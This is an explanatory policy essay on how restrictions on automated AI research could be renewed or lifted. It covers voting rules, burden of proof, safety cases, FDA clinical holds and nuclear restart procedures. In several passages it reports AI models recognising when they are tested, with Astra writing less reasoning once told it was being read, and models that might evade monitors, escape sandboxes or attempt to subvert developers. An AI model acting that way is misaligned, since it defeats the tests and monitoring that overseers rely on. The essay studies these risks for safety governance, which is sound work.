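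The danger that prompted an AI acceleration warning can continue without any such attacks, because the trained models, methods and chips remain. A restriction that works also prevents the accidents that might persuade reluctant members to renew it, so a more effective restriction is more likely to lose the 80% vote.

Ackerman himself criticised a similar fault in Poland's constitution. A Polish president can declare an emergency for up to 90 days, and the lower house can extend it once, by 60 days. The emergency must then end even if the danger remains, which Ackerman calls "an invitation to lawlessness" because the government may ignore the law. His own rule lets an overwhelming majority keep extending the emergency. But if the danger is constant and more than a fifth of the members always oppose the restriction, his rule also ends it, about a month later than Poland's would.

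His reasons for favouring the minority are also weaker here. Detention without evidence severely harms people who may be innocent, and the harm gets worse the longer it lasts. A restriction on research harms companies and patients every month, but the harm is spread more widely and may grow only in proportion to time. A government could still abuse the restriction, for instance by sparing companies it liked, so the fear of emergency powers becoming normal still applies.

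### Three repairs

One fix is to apply the rising supermajority only to the harshest measures. Renewing a complete halt on training, or a power to search company offices without a warrant, would need larger and larger majorities. Reporting duties, compulsory testing and perhaps a cap on computing power would continue under ordinary law. In the example with steady support, the halt would end after six months but inspectors would keep watching the companies. This comes close to the narrow, constant powers that Tribe and Gudridge preferred. The approach fails if only the halt is strong enough to contain the danger.

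Another option is to pass an ordinary law before the 80% vote. The emergency powers would give legislators about six months to write a lasting law, which would need only a simple majority. In both cases in the example, enough members support the restriction at six months to pass such a law, and 21 opponents could not stop them. However, the time is short. If a study began on the day of the first vote and took as long as METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic, legislators would have about 15 weeks left to draft and pass the law. In the US Senate, 41 members can usually block a bill by refusing to end debate, so the law would need more support there than the example suggests.

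The lasting law could also make emergency powers permanent, as Ackerman feared and as Congress did with most of the surveillance powers of 2001. An AI law would need its own exit condition, or it would only move the problem from a temporary statute to a permanent one. Even so, this repair suits a lasting danger best, because the emergency law covers the months when nobody knows much, and the legislature makes the longer decision after it has had time to study the danger.

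The third repair is to require a larger majority to lift the restriction rather than to renew it. The table compares the results if lifting the restriction takes 60 votes and every member who no longer supports it votes to lift it.

| Rule | Falling support | Steady support |
|---|---|---|
| Rising supermajority to renew | Ends after 6 months | Ends after 6 months |
| Simple majority to renew | Ends after 14 months | Continues |
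| 60 votes to lift | Ends after 20 months | Continues |

Requiring 60 votes protects against lifting the restriction too early, but 41 members could keep it in place long after the danger had passed. If the number needed to lift it rose over time, the restriction would become harder to remove the longer it lasted, whether or not it was still useful. A requirement that fell over time would make more sense. Lifting the restriction might take 60 votes in the first year, when there was little evidence and companies were pressing hardest, and a simple majority after that.

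### Whether Congress could bind its successors

A US statute could set any of these majorities, but it could not stop a later Congress from repealing them. The Supreme Court repeated in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012) that one Congress's statutes cannot bind the next. Ackerman agrees and rejects the view of the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule that Congress may protect a supermajority rule from repeal by a simple majority.

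Ackerman considers a case in which 75 senators vote to extend an emergency when the law requires 80. The same senators could then try to repeal the law, which formally takes only a simple majority in each house and the president's signature. He thinks many of them would hesitate to destroy a safeguard that Congress had adopted in calmer times, and that each failed attempt at repeal would strengthen it, though he admits that neither is guaranteed. An AI law would have no history of failed repeals behind it the first time a majority wanted to get round it.

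Courts might reject the law's voting rule even while the law stood. Ackerman is generally sceptical of attempts by Congress to change the majority needed to pass laws, and in the 1990s he opposed a rule requiring a 60% vote in the House of Representatives to raise taxes. When House members challenged that rule, a federal appeals court held that they had no standing to sue, though a dissenting judge would have found the rule unconstitutional.

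Ackerman defends his proposal as an exception. The Constitution lets Congress suspend *habeas corpus*, the right of prisoners to have a court review their detention, only during a rebellion or invasion. He argues that rising majorities help keep this power exceptional. A restriction on AI research would probably rest on Congress's power to regulate commerce, which it uses all the time, so his defence would not cover it.

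South Africa avoided these difficulties by putting its 60% rule in the constitution. Ackerman calls amending the US Constitution to adopt his proposal a "nonstarter", since it would need the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

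## Who has to prove what before a restriction is lifted

The evidence on whether to lift a restriction on automated AI research will often be unclear. Even if a voting rule sets how many legislators must agree to keep the restriction, a law needs to specify in advance who must supply the evidence, how strong it must be, and what happens if it is still inconclusive at the deadline. People often call all three the burden of proof, but a law can settle each one separately. For example, it could require a company to hand over its test results but still lift the restriction unless the agency found a danger in them.

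### When another period of waiting is worth its cost

Let *p* now stand for the chance that lifting the restriction leads to a disaster, *L* for the loss in that disaster, and *C* for the cost of keeping the restriction for another period. Waiting may remove only part of the risk, so let *r* be the share it removes. The government should keep the restriction if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C*/(*rL*).

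Suppose another period of restriction costs $50 billion and a disaster would cost $10 trillion (both figures are invented). If waiting removes all of the risk (*r* = 1), the break-even *p* is 0.5%. If waiting removes only a fifth (*r* = 0.2), the break-even *p* is 2.5%. A restriction is therefore easier to justify when people are using the time to improve safeguards. If *p* starts at 5% and each period removes a fifth of the remaining risk, *p* falls to 4%, 3.2%, 2.56% and then 2.05%. The government would lift the restriction after the fourth period, when *p* is first below 2.5%.

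The rule assumes that the government will eventually lift the restriction. If *r* is zero, then under the rule the government should lift it at once even when *p* is 50%, since waiting would only postpone the disaster. A government willing to keep the restriction permanently would instead compare *p* × *L* with everything people could gain from lifting it.

### How the burden decides close cases

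Suppose the break-even *p* is 2.5%, and honest experts give estimates between 0.5% and 5%. Neither the agency nor the company can then show which side of 2.5% *p* is on. With the same evidence, the restriction ends if the agency has to show that *p* is above 2.5%, and stays if the company has to show that *p* is below it.

How much the burden matters depends on the standard of proof. The table shows what happens to the restriction for different levels of confidence that *p* is below the break-even point.

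| Who must prove what | 5% confident | 30% confident | 60% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company must show safety, more likely than not | Stays | Stays | Ends | Ends |
| Company must show safety with 90% confidence | Stays | Stays | Stays | Ends |
| Agency must show danger, more likely than not | Stays | Stays | Ends | Ends |
| Agency must show danger with 90% confidence | Stays | Ends | Ends | Ends |

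If the standard is "more likely than not", who bears the burden of proof matters only in an exact tie. With a 90% standard, whoever bears the burden loses whenever confidence in their claim is between 10% and 90%, and most early assessments of AI risk would probably fall within that range. A law that assigns the burden without setting the standard therefore leaves much of the decision open.

The government could try to avoid the problem by averaging the estimates. If it thinks 0.5% and 5% are equally likely, the average is 2.75%, and it keeps the restriction. If it gives the lower figure a weight of 60%, the average is 2.3%, and it lifts the restriction. The outcome depends on the weights, and the experts would disagree about those too. The burden of proof stops mattering only when every reasonable estimate is on the same side of the break-even *p*. If the disaster would cost $100 trillion,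 for instance, the break-even *p* is 0.25%, and even the lowest estimate, 0.5%, justifies another period of waiting.

### The clinical hold

In US drug regulation, the default reverses once regulators object to a trial. A company that wants to test a new drug on people applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to the FDA, the trial can start after 30 days unless the agency imposes a *clinical hold*, an order that delays or suspends the trial. A trial on hold cannot proceed until the agency lifts the order.

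The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) lets the FDA put a drug trial on hold if it would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury. The FDA can also do this if the application has too little information to assess the risks, so it does not have to show that the drug is dangerous. Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the agency first tries to resolve the problem with the company. It can order the hold by telephone but must explain its reasons in writing within 30 days.

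The company must then correct the problems or otherwise satisfy the agency. FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds* (1998) added a requirement that the agency answer a complete response within 30 days of receiving it, by lifting or maintaining the hold and giving reasons. The 30 days don't start until the company has addressed every problem in the hold letter, and the FDA may continue the hold if it finds new problems in the response. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* says the company may not restart the trial until the agency notifies it, even if the 30 days have passed, but the company can ask the agency to reconsider.

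An AI law could copy the duty to give reasons within 30 days, but that deadline may be too long for explaining a restriction and too short for assessing a company. The US export controls on Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days, so a written explanation might have arrived after they ended. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, so an agency would need inspectors already inside the company to answer within a month. Officials could also keep refusing to lift a restriction, as long as they gave their reasons on time.

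Other rules combine the three choices differently:

| Rule | Who must make the case | If the regulator or reviewer does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical hold | The company, by answering every objection | The hold stays |
| Waiting period for a new AI model | The agency, to extend the wait | The restriction on that model ends |
| Licence to train or release a model | The developer | The developer may not proceed |
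| OpenAI's rule for serious security alerts | Staff, by showing that the alert is false | The company expects staff to pause the activity after 30 minutes |

Amodei's proposed law uses both defaults. Its waiting period lapses unless an agency extends it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he would also block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds if safety had not improved to match. The developer would bear the burden of proof at each threshold if it had to demonstrate that improvement. Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds.

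In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment, a US foreign policy institute, published a primer on *if-then commitments*, which make developers wait until they have adequate safeguards. If a model could guide a malicious user through producing a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to prevent people from extracting that help and terrorists from stealing the model. A developer that could not do both should not deploy the model or even store it. The burden clearly falls on the developer once a model has the dangerous capability, but somebody must first establish that it does, so a developer that tested poorly might never trigger its own commitment.

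### What a safety case contains

Developers would usually try to meet their burden of proof with a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines how this method, long used in safety-critical industries, could work for frontier AI. A safety case applies only to a given context, so a case for training a model offline would not justify connecting it to the internet. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. The paper uses "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

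One early safety case for misalignment covered nine ways the model could cause harm. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, the team defended a few dozen small claims instead of three large ones. It then wrote a couple of pages on each of the nine pathways, explaining how the evidence showed the risk was low.

If each of the nine pathways has a 0.5% chance of ending in disaster, and the chances are independent, the total risk is 1 − 0.995⁹, or about 4.4%. This is well above the break-even point of 2.5%, although each pathway alone is below it. The total leaves out any pathway the team did not think of.

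A safety case must also show that its safeguards do not fail together. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of attempting something harmful, its sandbox has a 10% chance of failing to contain it, and its monitors have a 10% chance of missing the attempt. If these failures are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1%. If any model that can escape the sandbox can also evade the monitors, the chance rises to 1%. If the model attempts harm only when it can get past both, it rises to 10%. Testing each safeguard separately could produce the same results in all three cases.

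### OpenAI's call for safety cases

OpenAI wants safety documentation before frontier training continues, ideally in the form of a safety case. In guidelines published on 28 September 2026, during its halt on training, the company called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make a safety case for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's guidelines for safe AI training would make it harder for a training team to approve its own work. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, says that someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the safety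 case. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI activates a plan to pause the affected runs.

Suppose any one of three reviewers can veto a run, and each has an independent 50% chance of spotting that a run is unsafe. Together they stop 87.5% of unsafe runs. If each also has an independent 10% chance of vetoing a safe run, they stop about 27% of safe runs. In practice the reviewers would share evidence, colleagues and an employer, so the benefit of adding reviewers would be smaller. The dissent helps by giving reviewers an argument that the training team did not write. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the power does not rest with one level of management.

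Thezvi considers the guidelines a large improvement, but doubts that following all of them would produce an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also worries about relying on a list of known risks. He wants OpenAI to count any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it. Otherwise, a developer could report no incidents for a year in which its safeguards had stopped several attempts.

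By November, OpenAI had added safety cases to its own process. The training team bears the burden of proof, but the company sets the standard and judges whether the team has met it. A law could keep most of this process and give the final decision to a regulator.

### When a model recognises the test

A safety case depends on tests, which models can sometimes recognise. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, says researchers found that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When they told Astra that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less.

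Suppose a model passes *n* tests without misbehaving, but recognises a share *s* of them and always behaves well in those. Only (1 − *s*)*n* tests provide any evidence. At 95% confidence, the model's rate of misbehaviour could then be as high as about

3/((1 − *s*)*n*)

With 3,000 clean tests, this upper limit is 0.1% if the model recognises none of them, 0.2% if it recognises half and 1% if it recognises nine in ten. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no evidence about how it behaves at other times.

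Recognising half of the tests is therefore less damaging than it sounds if the unrecognised tests are a fair sample, but they may not be. A test that gives a model the chance to seize control of a data centre probably looks more artificial than one that lets it fake a spreadsheet, so the tests that matter most could be the easiest to recognise. A model might also recognise a test without showing it.

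According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. If OpenAI had needed to prove that Astra was safe, the same finding would have prevented the release. Rodriguez likes the idea of checkpoints where a company must prove it can control a model before making it more powerful, because the delay lasts only as long as the company needs to produce that proof. But she thinks today's tests are not good enough to support such checkpoints.

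### Evidence that the developer controls

A regulator needs access to the models to design better tests, and developers decide how much access outsiders get. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot verify even OpenAI's published perplexity scores.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they will assess four claims:

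- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not make the model attempt subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection. If monitors cannot recognise subversive reasoning, a clean record may mean only that the monitors missed it.

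OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it establishes the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it weakens the report. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

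Employees can also become more reluctant to talk. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to its oversight bodies. One of them had helped to lead OpenAI's safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that the staff who first see risks need to be free to raise them and to work closely with outside experts. They say the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an interest in the dispute and acknowledge that there are other versions of events, but a safety case is less reliable if the people who know its weaknesses fear for their jobs.

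Placing the burden of proof on the developer can discourage it from withholding evidence, because the regulator can treat any claim the developer refuses to document as unproven. Redactions help the developer when the agency bears the burden instead. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to keep details from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a regulator with a duty of confidentiality.

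Even complete documents may be hard to judge. Thezvi doubts that a law could specify a risk report tightly enough to stop a determined company from gaming it. He writes that Anthropic has already produced one safety framework to satisfy California's AI law and another that it actually follows. An agency would need the expertise to reject a polished but unconvincing case.

### Who should lose when the evidence is unclear

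Governments that restrict lawful activity normally have to justify doing so, and free societies have particular reason to protect research. A developer can show that it has fixed a known flaw, but it can't show that no unknown flaws remain. To show directly, at 95% confidence, that a release has less than a 0.5% chance of causing a disaster, it would need about 600 comparable releases without one, and nobody can run that experiment. If officials demand such proof, they can keep the restriction forever without finding a danger.

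Delay can also be expensive. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, argues that an AI regulator would hobble the US technology sector and create long queues of models awaiting approval. He compares it to a "DMV", the US office that issues driving licences, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune replies that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Still, if the $50 billion in the earlier example is the cost of 90 days, each extra month costs about $17 billion. A government that puts the burden of proof on developers should be willing to spend heavily on reviewers.

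One reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they have the models, the logs and the staff who built them, so they can produce evidence far more easily than an agency can. Another is that they decide which experiments to run. If a restriction is lifted when the evidence is unclear, a developer has little reason to look for problems that might keep it in place. Keeping the restriction until the evidence is clear gives the developer a reason to investigate, though also a reason to hide anything bad it finds.

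The other main reason is that some harm cannot be undone. Thezvi quotes the commentator Sean Heelan, who argues that OpenAI should train models only if it can guarantee not to interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. Heelan thinks that if the guarantee is hard to give, that is the company's problem. Thezvi would accept some expected damage if it were limited and OpenAI could pay for it, but not if it could be catastrophic. This distinction is useful because courts can make a company pay for a damaged server afterward, but no company could pay for a $10 trillion disaster.

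The difficulty of proving a negative does not defeat this argument, because the law can require developers to show that the probability of harm is low, rather than zero. The evidence will still be indirect, coming from tests of individual safeguards and arguments about how they work together. Some developers accept the principle, including Altman and Brockman, who concede that interpreting any shared safety standards will take judgement. Amodei, by contrast, believes AI can be built safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, so doubt alone would not oblige it to stop.

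### Dividing the burden

A law can assign the burden of proving each part of the break-even rule to whoever knows most about it. The developer would have to show that *p* is low, because it knows its models and safeguards. The agency would have to show what another period of waiting would achieve, because the government knows how its inspection system and public defences are progressing. If the agency could show only that waiting would remove 5% of the risk, the break-even *p* in the example would rise to 10%. This would stop officials from renewing a restriction without using the time to reduce the risk. But it could also allow dangerous research because the government had failed to act, so the law should let the agency extend the restriction once if it has a funded plan to catch up.

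The burden of proof can also shift during a review. In a lawsuit that thezvi describes, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its guardrails. The state would have to persuade the court to impose the halt, and OpenAI would then need the third party's approval to end it. This resembles the clinical hold, where the agency must state its objections before the company has to answer them.

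The burden of proof could return to the agency once a developer passed a set of published tests. The agency might have 90 days to identify a specific defect, and the restriction would end if it found none. Suppose 100 developers pass, ten of them have a serious hidden defect, and the agency finds five of the ten. Five of the 95 that go ahead, or about 5%, still have a defect. If one defect in five leads to disaster, *p* is about 1%. That risk is acceptable if waiting would remove only a fifth of it, but not if waiting would remove all of it. If models recognise the published tests, far more than ten of the 100 developers could have a hidden defect.

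For the largest training runs, the developer should therefore keep the burden of proof even after it passes the tests. The agency should still have to answer by a deadline and list its objections, as the FDA does. If it misses the deadline, an independent panel could decide on the available evidence, so that neither a danger nor a delay continues just because officials failed to reply.

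## How shut nuclear plants are allowed to restart

When a US nuclear plant shuts down over serious safety failings, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the plant's operator a written list of problems to fix before the reactor may run again. The procedure is in the NRC's *Inspection Manual Chapter 0350* (2023). An earlier version governed the restart of Davis-Besse in Ohio, which stayed shut for two years after staff found severe corrosion in 2002.

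### The procedure

The NRC grades safety problems by colour, from green through white and yellow to red. A plant whose performance falls into the worst overall category goes under Chapter 0350 automatically. In other cases, such as after a serious accident, officials decide whether to use this special procedure. They are more likely to use it if the operator is still finding out what is wrong, and may keep the plant under normal supervision if the operator understands its problems and has a plan to fix them.

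The steps are as follows:

1. The NRC sets up an oversight panel of managers and inspectors from its regional office and headquarters.
2. The panel reviews the plant's last year of operation and writes a restart checklist, with a document explaining why each item is on it.
3. The operator investigates the causes and makes repairs, and inspectors verify them.
4. The panel holds public meetings, usually every quarter, with one on readiness near the plant just before the decision.
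5. The panel makes a recommendation. The head of the regional office decides, with the agreement of two senior officials at headquarters. If the NRC's commissioners ordered the shutdown, they may have to approve the restart too.
6. The panel keeps supervising the plant after restart, typically for three to six months.

The panel can add items while the plant is shut. A problem graded white or worse qualifies even if it is unrelated to the original shutdown. Anything that leaves the NRC without assurance that the operator can run the plant safely also qualifies, which gives officials a lot of discretion. They can also postpone some repairs until after the restart, but they have to record why.

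Some of the NRC's usual performance indicators are of little use while a plant is shut, and they stay unreliable for a while after it restarts. The panel makes up for this with extra inspections. A regulator that halted AI training would have a similar gap in its measurements.

### What Davis-Besse had to fix

Davis-Besse shut for refuelling on 16 February 2002. On 6 March, staff found a cavity in the steel head of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through small cracks for a long time and corroded the steel. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called this the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The NRC, which now had to judge whether the plant was safe, had earlier let it postpone the shutdown in which staff found the damage. According to GAO, NRC inspectors had also known of signs of leaks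 and corrosion but had not recognised their importance.

A week after the discovery, the operator, FirstEnergy, agreed not to restart without the NRC's approval. The panel issued its checklist in August. The final version, in the NRC's *Approval to Restart the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2004), had 31 items:

| Subject | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root causes | 2 | Why the reactor head corroded |
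| Equipment | 6 | Replacing the head |
| Safety programmes | 9 | How staff find and correct faults |
| Management and staff | 2 | Whether changes in management had worked |
| Readiness | 4 | How operators ran the plant's systems |
| Licensing | 7 | Missing X-ray records for a weld on the new head |
| Earlier commitments | 1 | Whether FirstEnergy had kept the promises it made in March 2002 |

The NRC never established exactly how the corrosion had progressed, because there was too little physical evidence. It judged FirstEnergy's explanation plausible, based on earlier cases of boric acid corrosion. It accepted the remaining uncertainty because FirstEnergy was replacing the damaged head with one from a cancelled plant in Michigan. Inspectors checked that the new head met the industry's engineering code, and FirstEnergy tested it for leaks at normal operating temperature and pressure.

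An AI company that could not explain why its models had attacked an outside service would have no such replacement. It could retrain the models, but the new ones might have the same fault, and there is no engineering code to check them against.

### Judging management and safety culture

FirstEnergy concluded that its managers had put production first and done the minimum needed to satisfy regulators, so staff had come to accept corroded equipment. In February 2003, the NRC found this analysis too narrow because FirstEnergy had not examined its engineering department and corporate management closely enough. FirstEnergy expanded the analysis, and the NRC accepted it in July.

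The NRC (2004) inspected management in three phases, checking whether FirstEnergy had found the right causes, then whether it had made suitable changes, and finally whether the changes were working. In the last phase, inspectors examined FirstEnergy's own assessments, an outside assessment, and the programme through which employees could raise concerns. A consultancy, Performance, Safety, and Health Associates, had also studied the plant's safety culture in February 2003 (*Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station*, 2003).

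By late 2003, FirstEnergy had replaced the head at Davis-Besse and finished other repairs, but the NRC kept the plant shut because its safety culture had not improved enough, according to *Chillin' at the NRC* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group. In a staff survey, 70% of the plant's workforce felt free to raise concerns with management. The group points out that the NRC's own staff did no better, with only 69% willing to use the agency's procedures for dissent. The two questions are different, but the comparison shows that such a figure means little without an agreed pass mark.

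In its restart letter, the NRC wrote that the changes had been effective enough to give "reasonable assurance" that the failures would not recur, and that FirstEnergy planned further improvements. The letter set no threshold for how effective the changes had to be. The report on the final inspection of this item is dated 31 March, 23 days after the NRC approved the restart (NRC, 2004). Several other items also relied on inspection reports that the agency had not yet issued, so outsiders could not check all the evidence before the decision.

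An AI regulator could include safety culture on a restart checklist. One reason to do so is that researchers fired from OpenAI have complained that their former colleagues were afraid to speak. The regulator would have to interview staff confidentially and decide in advance what answers would be good enough.

### When the operator said it was ready

On 23 November 2003, after 21 months of shutdown, FirstEnergy told the NRC that the plant and its staff were ready apart from a few remaining jobs. The NRC planned a meeting on restart for 18 December but postponed it because equipment had malfunctioned, operators had made mistakes and inspectors had found further problems. FirstEnergy's own assessments had missed several of them.

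The inspectors came back, watched the operators around the clock and saw no significant problems. *Recommendation for NRC to Approve Restart of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (Grobe, 2004) reports that the panel concluded the NRC had completed the work needed to resolve the checklist. The NRC approved the restart on 8 March 2004.

FirstEnergy had hoped to restart on 4 December 2002. When it moved the date to early 2003, it also raised one estimate of its recovery costs from $50–70 million to $115 million, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. These costs gave it a strong incentive to believe it was ready. OpenAI had a strong incentive too in September 2026, when it was halting its most valuable work, but unlike FirstEnergy, it made the restart decision itself.

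### How the checklist grew

The NRC's *Davis-Besse Oversight Panel Restart Checklist, Revision 1* (October 2002) had 28 items. The revision added the plant's radiation protection programme and a sump that supplies water for emergency cooling. By July 2003 the panel had added four more items and removed one that largely duplicated another.

One addition concerned the high-pressure pumps that inject cooling water in an emergency. The company had discovered that fine debris passing through the sump could damage them. Nuclear Engineering International reported that FirstEnergy's first design for a self-cleaning filter failed in tests, which further delayed the restart. The NRC approved a solution in February 2004.

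Investigators also found faults much older than the corrosion. Greenpeace's *Request for Enforcement Action* quotes the plant's reports on several of them. For example, valves on a device for analysing gas inside the containment building had apparently been closed since the plant started up in 1977, so the device could not work. In such cases, the checklist may grow because people are looking properly for the first time, without the regulator having raised its standards.

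Additions can still prolong a shutdown considerably. If a checklist starts with *N* items, and each month inspectors close *c* items and add *a* new ones, it takes

*T* = *N*/(*c* − *a*)

months to clear. With 30 items and three closed a month, a fixed list takes 10 months. Adding one item a month makes it 15 months, adding two makes it 30, and adding three means the list is never finished.

If flaws were as numerous as the 18,000 that Anthropic says it has fixed, a regulator that added every new one to an AI company's restart checklist would never let the company restart. If the regulator could add nothing, a company could restart with a serious flaw that everybody knew about. A scale like the NRC's colour scale would avoid both outcomes, because only problems above a stated level of seriousness have to go on the list. AI has no comparable scale, though the one Anthropic and other companies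 are drafting for jailbreaks could cover one kind of problem.

Inspectors found that the programme for correcting faults still had deficiencies, but judged it good enough for a restart. The panel accepted this, and FirstEnergy promised further improvements during the next operating cycle.

### What happened after the restart

The reactor shut down again one day after restarting because of malfunctioning valves that were not on the NRC's checklist, according to Public Citizen's *Davis-Besse Nuclear Plant Shutdown*. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that had asked the NRC to revoke the plant's licence, argued that inspectors should have caught the fault. FirstEnergy replied that it had expected to find some problems. Both could be right, since some faults appear only when a plant is running, but a checklist can cover only the problems someone has thought to look for.

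The NRC had prepared for FirstEnergy to miss problems. When it approved the restart, it ordered the company to hire outside organisations every year for five years to assess operations, engineering, fault correction and safety culture. FirstEnergy had to tell the NRC who the assessors were 90 days before each assessment and hand over all the results within 45 days of its completion. It also had to shut the plant partway through the operating cycle to look for leaks.

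The special panel stayed until 2005, much longer than the three to six months expected under the current manual. The NRC (2005) announced the panel's end in May, after more than a year of safe operation, and returned the plant to normal oversight on 1 July, with extra inspections. That October, a staff survey again found problems with how freely people could raise safety concerns, and the NRC (2006) sent inspectors to check whether FirstEnergy's response had worked. Restoring the safety culture took longer than replacing the reactor head, and a single inspection before restart could not show that the improvement would last.

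### Two longer shutdowns

Three Mile Island Unit 1, in Pennsylvania, was shut for refuelling in March 1979 when the reactor next to it partly melted down. The accident did not damage Unit 1, but the NRC ordered it to stay shut until the agency had held public hearings. It then emerged that some operators had cheated in their licensing exams and that corrosion had cracked thousands of tubes in the plant's steam generators.

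A local group, People Against Nuclear Energy, also argued that the NRC had to consider the psychological harm a restart could do to people living nearby. A federal appeals court agreed, but the Supreme Court overruled it in 1983. The NRC voted to allow the restart in May 1985. Opponents went back to court and delayed it until October, more than six years after the accident.

The shutdown of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on Japan's west coast, lasted even longer. The plant belongs to TEPCO, whose Fukushima Daiichi plant melted down in 2011. The last of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's seven reactors stopped in March 2012. Japan created a new nuclear regulator that year and introduced stricter safety rules in 2013. Units 6 and 7 passed the main safety review in 2017, but in 2021 the regulator banned TEPCO from operating the plant because of security failures. An employee had used a colleague's identity card to enter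 the control room, and equipment for detecting intruders had not been working properly.

The regulator lifted the ban in December 2023. TEPCO then waited for the consent of the governor of Niigata, the surrounding prefecture, who gave it in November 2025. Japanese law does not require this consent, but in practice power companies do not restart reactors without it. TEPCO restarted Unit 6 on 21 January 2026, stopped it the next day after an alarm went off as operators withdrew control rods, and started it again in February.

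| | Davis-Besse | Three Mile Island Unit 1 | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Unit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time shut | About 2 years | More than 6 years | Almost 14 years |
| Original cause | Corrosion at the plant itself | An accident at the reactor next door | The aftermath of an accident at another plant |
| Who could block a restart | The NRC | The NRC, and courts for a time | The national regulator, and in practice the governor |
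| New requirements during the shutdown | Items for faults found in inspections | New safety rules, further hearings and repairs | New safety rules, then security improvements |

Davis-Besse had the worst original damage of the three plants but the shortest shutdown. Three cases are too few to prove a pattern, but Davis-Besse's operator had a defined fault to repair, and one agency could make the decision. At the other two plants, the operator had to wait for rules that the authorities were still writing, and for the agreement of people whose concerns repairs could not resolve.

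An acceleration warning would put AI companies in a position closer to Three Mile Island Unit 1's. A company that had had no accident might have to stop because AI was speeding up research across the industry. The NRC now treats such cases separately, under *Inspection Manual Chapter 0375* (2025), which covers long shutdowns that are not due to poor performance. An AI law could likewise have one checklist for the whole industry and a separate one for a company with failings of its own. Otherwise, a company that had fixed its own problems would not know what else had to happen before it could restart.

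### What a reactor restart cannot teach an AI regulator

An AI regulator could copy much of this procedure by giving each item a written reason, naming the official who decides, and having its own inspectors test a company's claim to be ready. It would also need enough staff, since the NRC warns that a plant under Chapter 0350 takes up far more of its resources than an ordinary one and can draw inspectors away from other plants.

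The comparison is weaker for what the regulator is approving. The NRC had licensed Davis-Besse's design in 1977, so inspectors could compare each pump and valve with its specification. Apart from repairs and new parts, the reactor they allowed to restart was the same one that had shut down. An AI research programme is meant to produce systems that differ from earlier ones. Inspectors could check the company's security, monitoring and management before research resumed, but they could not inspect models it had yet to train. Approval to resume could therefore cover only a limited range of new models, with another examination before the company went beyond that range.

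A reactor also has a known safe state. Operators have decades of experience stopping the chain reaction and keeping the fuel cool. When the valves failed at Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy could shut the reactor down and repair them. An AI company that found a dangerous fault the day after resuming could stop training too, but it would still have whatever model it had trained by then, and stopping would not recover any copy that had already been stolen.

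Nuclear inspectors can learn a lot before a reactor produces any power, as they did when FirstEnergy tested the new reactor head for leaks at full pressure. The nearest AI equivalent is a small training run, which may not reveal how a large one will behave.

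## Lifting in stages, with probation and snap-back

A regulator that cannot test full-scale AI research in advance can allow it a little at a time and learn from each step:

1. Rank the restrictions by how easily the regulator could undo the effects of lifting them.
2. Lift the one whose removal is easiest to reverse.
3. Supervise the newly permitted work closely, for longer than a problem usually takes to show. This is the *probation period*.
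4. Decide whether to take the next step, extend the probation or go back.

Reimposing a lifted restriction quickly requires a procedure that everyone has agreed on beforehand, known as *snap-back*. Without one, the government would have to argue for the restriction again while companies continued the research. US officials restored access to Mythos 5 in stages, starting with selected American organisations, but published no test for moving to the next stage.

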